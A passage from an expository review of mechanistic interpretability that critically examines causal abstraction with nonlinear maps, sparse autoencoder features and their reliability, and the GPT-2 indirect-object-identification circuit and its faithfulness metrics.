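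The simplest map leaves the activations unchanged, which assumes that individual neurons hold the variables. A linear map rotates them, which assumes that variables lie along directions. A nonlinear map can transform them in any reversible way. In Othello, one such map replaces m (mine or yours) and p (the player to move) with m·p (black or white) and p. It is reversible because multiplying m·p by p restores m. If we allow this map, "black and white" describes the network as well as "mine and yours" does.

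### Why an unrestricted map proves nothing

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any invertible function, a network matches every algorithm that meets five conditions together with it:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. They prove that this almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights.
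- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, so it and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

The theorem covers swaps whose inserted values come from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally use.

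The proof essentially builds a lookup table. The map can turn each activation vector into a list in which every entry is, in effect, a serial number for the input. Any entry then contains enough information to work out v₁, v₂ or anything else the algorithm needs. If we copy the v₁ entry from input 17 into the list for input 42, we get a combination that no single input produces. The map can therefore convert that combination back into any unused activation vector, and we choose one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough vectors, because the real numbers can't be listed one by one. The intervention always succeeds, but the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

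The paper's abstract describes this as matching any network to any algorithm. The theorem is narrower, because the fifth condition requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. But two algorithms can give the same answers through completely different steps, and interpretability researchers want to identify those steps.

In experiments on small networks trained on the matching task, linear maps worked well in early layers but much worse in the third. Nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so whether a researcher would conclude that the network computes v₁ and v₂ early on and combines them later depends on the choice of map. The experiments go further than the theorem because they also include networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In these networks, the most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

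Sutter and colleagues then tested the Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They looked for an algorithm that uses the order of the names to pick the answer. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps achieved 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though these models contain no learned algorithm to find. For the largest model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000.

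### Can anything justify linear maps?

The natural reply is to restrict the maps. Williams and colleagues, who hold that different descriptions of a network can serve different purposes, cite causal abstraction as a framework for this view. But even someone who welcomes several descriptions needs a way to reject some of them, and without limits on the maps they can reject almost none. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that an experiment identifies only a class of explanations that it can't distinguish. To narrow the class, researchers need either more varied interventions or further assumptions, such as a limit on the map.

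Most researchers assume that features are linear. The best argument for this is that attention heads and neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next layer can read a property directly if it is represented as a direction. In Othello-GPT, the next layer can read "mine" directly, but it would have to compute "black" first. Nanda and colleagues suggest a similar reason for linear features, though they leave a full explanation to later work. This is a good reason to look for linear features that the next layer uses, but it doesn't imply that all features are linear, because a network can also store information in a form that later layers have to unpack.

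Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of more complex arrangements, such as days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still isolate the circle because it lies in a plane, but no single direction gives the day.

In the experiments with the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's performance, so linear maps seem more trustworthy than nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

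Whether a representation is linear also depends on how people define the property. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. Linearity can therefore help researchers choose between labels, as it did in Othello, but they need other evidence to support the choice, such as the attention heads that follow one player's moves.

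Another restriction is that the map must work on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as one would expect from a lookup table.

The Othello experiments do much better by this standard. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read boards from ordinary games, not to make the network predict particular moves. They chose the starting layer that gave the best results, but this left them much less freedom than training a map on the network's answers would have. Their edits produced the right moves even on boards that no legal game can reach. This supports the claim that the network uses a board, whether or not the probe is linear.

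## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a network's activations into thousands of directions, and people work out afterwards what each direction might represent. They don't have to choose in advance which properties to look for, as they do with a probe. This appeals to anyone who wants an inventory of everything a network represents, but the inventory could be wrong in several ways. The activations may not be sums of a few meaningful directions. Even if they are, the SAE may have found the wrong directions, or people may have mislabelled the right ones.

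### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

Researchers first run a network on a large amount of text and store the activation vectors from one place in it, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They then train the autoencoder to reproduce each vector x from a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Its first half, the encoder, works like a layer of neurons:

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

The list f is usually much longer than x. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call each entry a *latent*, to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from the features of the network itself. The second half, the decoder, has a direction d of length 1 for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds up the results, plus a constant vector c:

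x̂ = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₘ·dₘ + c

The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, without using fewer latents. Some newer versions enforce sparsity differently. For example, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

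The loss does not account for meaning or for what the network does with x in later layers. The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores many rarely active features as overlapping directions. If that is true, the sparsest accurate description of the network's activations should recover those features, though simple examples show that it may not.

### When the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one

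Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose it has a vector of length 1 for each colour and each shape, and all six vectors are at right angles to each other. It represents a blue square by adding the vectors for "blue" and "square". One dictionary has a latent for each of the six properties, while another has a latent for each of the nine combinations, with a direction halfway between the vectors for its colour and shape.

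| Dictionary | Latents | Active for a blue square | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | 0 | 2λ |
| Combinations | 9 | "blue square" at 1.41 | 0 | 1.41λ |

An ordinary encoder can produce the second dictionary's activations. For example, the "blue square" latent can take twice the dot product of its direction with x and subtract 1.41, which gives 1.41 for a blue square and exactly 0 for a blue circle. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so for any sparsity penalty λ above zero, the loss is lower with the nine combinations, even though only six variables generated the data. An autoencoder with only six latents has no room for the nine combinations, so the units an autoencoder finds depend on its chosen size.

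In *feature splitting*, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for Base64 text became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Some splits may add useful detail, but the coloured shapes example shows that a larger dictionary's latents can also match the variables behind the data less closely than a smaller one's.

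*Feature absorption* requires no extra latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose that every word starting with L adds a vector l of length 1 to the activation, and that "lion" also adds a vector n of length 1 at right angles to l. A dictionary with the directions l and n incurs a penalty of 2λ for "lion". If the second latent instead points halfway between l and n, it can reconstruct "lion" on its own with a penalty of 1.41λ. The first latent must then be inactive on "lion". This happens if its encoder direction is l − n instead of l, because the contributions of l and n cancel.

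The first latent now means "starts with L, except for *lion*". Its strongest examples all start with L, so a person would label it "starts with L" and might never notice the exception. Someone who switched the latent off to test whether the network uses first letters would also get a misleading result for "lion", because the other latent's contribution would still include the vector l.

### The early evidence from Anthropic

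In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail, including a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and no neuron responds specifically to Arabic script.

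When they removed the latent's contribution while the model processed an Arabic text, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that followed. When they fixed the latent at its highest observed value after the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model continued in Arabic script. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence that the latent corresponds to something the model uses. A separate autoencoder, trained on a second model with a different random initialization, also found an Arabic latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

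In 2024, Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The most famous latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced replies claiming to be the bridge. This demonstrates that the direction can push the output towards the bridge. The removal of the Arabic latent at its normal strength is better evidence of how a model uses such directions in ordinary text, because it did not involve an extreme value.

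These experiments are good evidence that some sparse directions have clear meanings and affect the output, but they don't establish that a whole dictionary is correct. Bricken and colleagues say they chose the latents for close study because they were easy to analyse. Even the Arabic latent misses some Arabic text, such as several occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. The researchers took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

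### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If there is one correct dictionary and autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two, with 32,768 latents each, on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random initial weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when they matched by encoder directions as when they matched by decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in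 both cases.

The autoencoders trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their latents. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the latents in each were in none of the other eight. Agreement rose with longer training but fell as dictionaries got larger, so making autoencoders bigger does not seem to make them learn the same latents.

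Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A second run would have produced a substantially different dictionary, so one autoencoder's dictionary can't be treated as the list of a model's features. The result is not an argument against sparse directions in general, because latents found in only one run can still be interpretable.

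Defenders can point out that the amount of disagreement depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when they used the sparsity penalty in the formula above instead of TopK, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries found that over 90% of latents were shared. The Arabic latent even recurred in a different model.

But recurrence is only weak evidence that a dictionary is correct. In the example of the coloured shapes, every run with enough latents would be pushed towards the nine combinations for the same reason, so all of them could converge on the wrong units. Latents may also match for a trivial reason. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection, had started from the same random seed, and they suspect this is why another team found matching latents in neighbouring layers.

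### Is there a right size?

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary contains *canonical* units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test for completeness, they inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A latent should improve the reconstruction if it contains information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and worsen it if it duplicates something already there, because the same contribution is then added twice. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

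The reconstruction error fell with every doubling of the dictionary's size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, although later doublings reduced it less.

To find out whether the latents can be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the dictionary's 49,152 latents. This *meta-SAE* had only 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Its latents resembled those of a small autoencoder trained in the ordinary way on GPT-2's activations.

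Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the parts carry information about the whole. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the missing 45% could include whatever makes Einstein different from other famous German scientists. The network also need not use a decomposition just because one exists. GPT-2 might treat Einstein as a single thing even though the direction for him is close to a sum of others.

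The experiments undermine the idea that a large enough autoencoder will find the basic units, since small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain latents that look like combinations. They don't prove that "scientist" is a more basic unit than "Einstein". Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

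A large dictionary has too many latents for people to label, so researchers use language models to describe the latents and score the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores much as others had tested saliency maps in 2018. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

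One copy of the model had random weights with the same mean and variance as the originals. A second also had random weights but kept the trained token embeddings. A third used the weights the model had before training. In a control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so even the word "the" had no consistent representation.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents. A language model described the text that activated each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in small models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

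The labels for the random networks may have been correct. Random weights turn the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that fires on "the", and the description "the word *the*" will be correct. But a description can fit the activations well because of the input text, so a good label does not show that the latent reflects a computation the network learned.

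Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the network builds up more abstract features. In the random copies, latents continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the January 2026 revision, Heap and colleagues limit the claim to the metrics and state that autoencoders may capture more from trained networks than from random ones.

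That narrower claim is correct. The experiment does not weaken the evidence from the Arabic latent, because that evidence came from effects on the model's predictions, and a network with random weights makes no sensible predictions for an intervention to disturb.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

Good labels and accurate reconstructions are only indirect signs that a dictionary is useful, so two teams asked whether autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting a property of a text from a model's activations. If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads only a few of them should need less data than an ordinary probe and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

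In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they found the sparse autoencoder latents for Gemma-2-9B whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on 16 or 128 of them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly.

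Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks, for each task, the method that does best on separate validation data, since picking by test score would inflate the result. They compared the test scores of these choices with and without autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding these probes also brought no average improvement when data were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than an ordinary probe when training examples were mislabelled, and they did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

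In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. Their own autoencoder probes, which used only the last token of a text, beat the alternatives on 2.2% of tasks. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had done, but the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. Once these could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared when the team found a strong enough alternative.

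In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for one safety task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They used a chat version of the same Gemma model and about 4,000 training examples, some of which contained jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on data sets and jailbreaks not used in training, and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

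They scored each probe by how often it ranks a harmful request above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

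Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But both had helped to develop sparse autoencoders, so they had little reason to want this outcome. Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

The studies can't establish that the latents are not the model's real concepts. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples and can use any direction in the activation space, so it may do well by combining dozens of things that the model keeps separate, or by reading information that the model never uses. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short description of it.

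Some findings bear directly on the dictionaries and their labels. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The autoencoder must have discarded information that helps to recognise harmful intent, so its dictionary is incomplete. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identifies texts about Italy almost perfectly (0.989), but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had apparently learned an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, since its score fell from 0.99 on English texts to 0.64 after the team translated them into French.

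### Newer architectures and unknown concepts

One response to these failures is to build better autoencoders. Smith and colleagues single out the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own, which makes it harder for a narrow latent like "lion" to take over part of a general one. They think it has made substantial progress on absorption and on latents that merge separate features.

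It is unclear whether such improvements lead to better results elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the Matryoshka type. Newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. They suggest in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error, which developers have worked hardest to reduce, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

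Another response is that detecting a known property was the wrong test. Someone who already has labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them. An autoencoder might be more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), takes this position.

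Both critical studies contain such discoveries. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless data set contained questions, so an ordinary probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the linear probe's excellent score depended partly on the autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that distinguished human from ChatGPT writing fired mainly on full stops. In that data set, the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

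Kantamneni and colleagues then found the same flaw without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. But they already knew about the flaw, and a fair comparison would give both methods to people who don't. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

A dictionary also has to meet a much lower standard to be useful for discovery. A latent that reveals a flaw in the data is useful even if another training run would not have found it, because the researcher can check the data directly. Researchers can use autoencoders this way while remaining agnostic about whether the latents are the network's own units, much as van Fraassen's physicist can use electrons in calculations without believing in them. But defending autoencoders on these grounds means giving up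 the original hope of a complete inventory of features. An autoencoder that leaves out features can still lead to discoveries, but it cannot establish that a model has no feature for deception.

### Curved representations

Autoencoders also assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, and better training can't remove this assumption. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type of autoencoder builds in some assumption about how a network encodes concepts, and that this determines which concepts the autoencoder can detect. In the paper's tests on artificial data with a known structure, autoencoders failed to recover the concepts when the data did not fit their assumption.

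There is good evidence that many concepts do not fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents things that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour. The activations lay along curves and curved surfaces, with similar values close together. These shapes also affect the model's behaviour. When the team moved an activation gradually from the typical position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

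An autoencoder can still reproduce a curve, but not in only one way. Suppose that a concept lies on a circle of radius 1 and that its values are spread evenly around it. Three latents can represent every point, with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. For a point at angle θ, the latent whose direction is at angle θᵢ needs the strength

fᵢ = ⅔·(1 + cos(θ − θᵢ))

At θ = 0°, the strengths are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the three contributions add up to the right point. The reconstruction error is zero everywhere on the circle, and the strengths always add up to 2. But three latents at 60°, 180° and 300° give the same error and the same penalty. The nearest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two dictionaries would have no latents in common, although both reconstruct the circle perfectly.

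Bhalla and colleagues propose that this kind of freedom explains the disagreement between seeds. This works well for concepts like temperature. It is less obviously relevant to the latent for country names in Supreme Court citations, which doesn't seem to be part of any continuous range, and it doesn't explain why larger dictionaries keep capturing information that smaller ones lack.

They distinguish three ways in which latents can cover a curved shape. In *compact capture*, a small group of latents represents the whole shape, as in the circle example. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own patch. *Dilution* is a mixture of the two, in which many latents cover overlapping regions of different sizes. In tests on artificial data that combined several known shapes, the autoencoder came closest to compact capture when about four latents were active at a time. In real language models, the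 team found dilution.

This also affects the labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where much of the research team is based, gives the example of a temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B. A latent at one end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and a latent at the other end is about extreme heat. Each label is accurate as far as it goes, but reading them separately would not show that the model represents temperatures on a single scale. Changing one latent may also be a poor way to intervene, because it moves the activation in a straight line off the curve instead of along it to another temperature.

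Bhalla and colleagues recover whole shapes by grouping latents that tend to fire together or tend not to, then examining the space that each group covers. Two latents for opposite ends of a scale rarely fire at the same time, so rarely firing together can also be a sign that latents belong to the same shape. The method recovered the known shapes in the artificial data and found some new ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They still consider it unreliable for real models because a latent can belong to several shapes at once.

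If Bhalla and colleagues are right, the early experiments found something real but described it too simply. A direction for cold weather can be sparse, meaningful and able to change the output, and still be only one of many possible ways to divide up a curve. The idea that the network's units are curved shapes is also a hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues write that they use the term "manifold" partly out of convention and "partly hope", because they don't yet know whether real representations meet its strict mathematical definition.

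## A circuit for completing names in GPT-2, and its rivals

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network gets from its input to its answer, which even a correct list of features would not explain. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a detailed circuit for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit is meant to explain how the model completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to".

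The natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is known as indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the other (e^3.56). The correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

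The logit difference compares only the two names. GPT-2 gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, since many other words could come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts a success only when the right name is the model's first choice. The circuit is therefore an account of how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John, not of how it decides that a name should come next.

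### How the circuit picks "Mary"

The proposed algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assign this work to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the example, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* provide the same information by a longer route. *Previous token heads* have already copied information about "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
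2. At the last word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) read this record from the second "John" and pass it to the name movers.
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to earlier names and copy them to the output. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

Two *negative name movers* make the model less likely to output the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, so that its mistakes add less to the training loss. The seventh class consists of eight *backup name movers*, which copy the name only if the regular ones fail.

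Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces what one head sends to one destination with what that head would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and leaves its effect on other heads unchanged. They found three heads that directly raise the logit difference, then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back to the input.

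They also tested the roles they had assigned to the heads. They used the weights of each name mover to calculate what it would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name had a different position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

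If GPT-2 relies on repetition, as the algorithm implies, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues split the text into two sentences and inserted a third between them, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the mistakes. The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

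### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues removed all the attention heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as where a name belongs, but discards which name is repeated. They left the MLP blocks in place. Removing any one block except the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task when they removed all the blocks after the first, so the blocks contribute something that the circuit does not explain.

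They then applied three criteria. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit.

*Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same heads. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one of them. Either copy is a perfectly faithful circuit, but if we remove it, the circuit is empty while the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore compared F(C without K) with F(M without K) for sets K of heads in the circuit. The gaps were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when a search chose heads one at a time to maximize the gap, it reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

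*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads whose removal made its contribution visible. With that set removed, removing the head as well changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The high faithfulness score is weaker evidence for the full circuit than it seems, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the model's performance, missing it by only 0.1. The full circuit did better when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the targeted search found large gaps between the model and both circuits. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why those combinations mattered. Their full circuit describes the intact model fairly well on average, but it does not reliably predict what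 the model does when heads are removed.

### Heads that take over after a removal

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check whether they had missed any copies of the three name movers, they removed all three at once and expected the logit difference to fall sharply. It fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to do the same job.

Of the eight replacements, four behaved much like regular name movers before the removal. Two others attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this. Makelov and colleagues cite later work that found backup behaviour in large language models too.

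This is an example of the Hydra effect. If we judged the name movers only by removing them, they would seem hardly to matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. Path patching avoids this error because it measures a head's direct contribution before other heads can adjust. Backup heads also make it unclear what belongs in a circuit. Nearly a third of the 26 heads are included because of what they do after other heads are removed, which is relevant to how robust the behaviour is but not to how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence.

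### One circuit with many scores

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that such a test involves:

- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to remove a part entirely or only one of its connections;
- what to insert instead, such as zeros, an average, or the value from another sentence;
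- whether to do this at every word or only at certain positions;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. When they varied the choices for the name-completion circuit, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name. Inserting values from another sentence generally gave lower scores than inserting averages, and removing connections gave higher scores than removing whole heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the test that best matches this description gave a median score well over 100%.

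The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, the circuit scores 2.5/2.5, or 100%. If we divide first, the scores are 75% and 200%, and their average is 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores, and that the scores for individual sentences vary widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 87% can therefore combine sentences on which the circuit's logit difference is far larger than the model's with others on which it is far smaller.

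Even when a network's algorithm is known, which connections count as part of the circuit can depend on how the test removes them. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms. One of them calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". A connection in this network carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input of a given length. If we replace its value with one from another input of the same length, nothing changes, so the connection seems unnecessary. If we replace it with zero, the network loses the positions and fails. In earlier work, three automatic methods for finding circuits had failed to recover the supposedly correct circuit because they used one kind of removal and the answer key was based on the other. With matching removals, all three recovered it perfectly.

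The two answers are compatible because one circuit does the whole task and the other does only the part that varies between inputs. Similarly, inserting zeros in GPT-2 tests for the machinery that makes it output a name at all, while inserting averages takes it as given that the output will be a name. So Miller and colleagues' results do not mean that circuits are arbitrary, but a faithfulness score is almost meaningless without a description of how components were removed. The variation between individual sentences is a more serious problem, because no choice of task explains why a circuit matches the model only on average.

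### When a successful patch misleads

If features are directions, a researcher may want to change the activations along one direction and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output. Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in values from a run where the input was 5.

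| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

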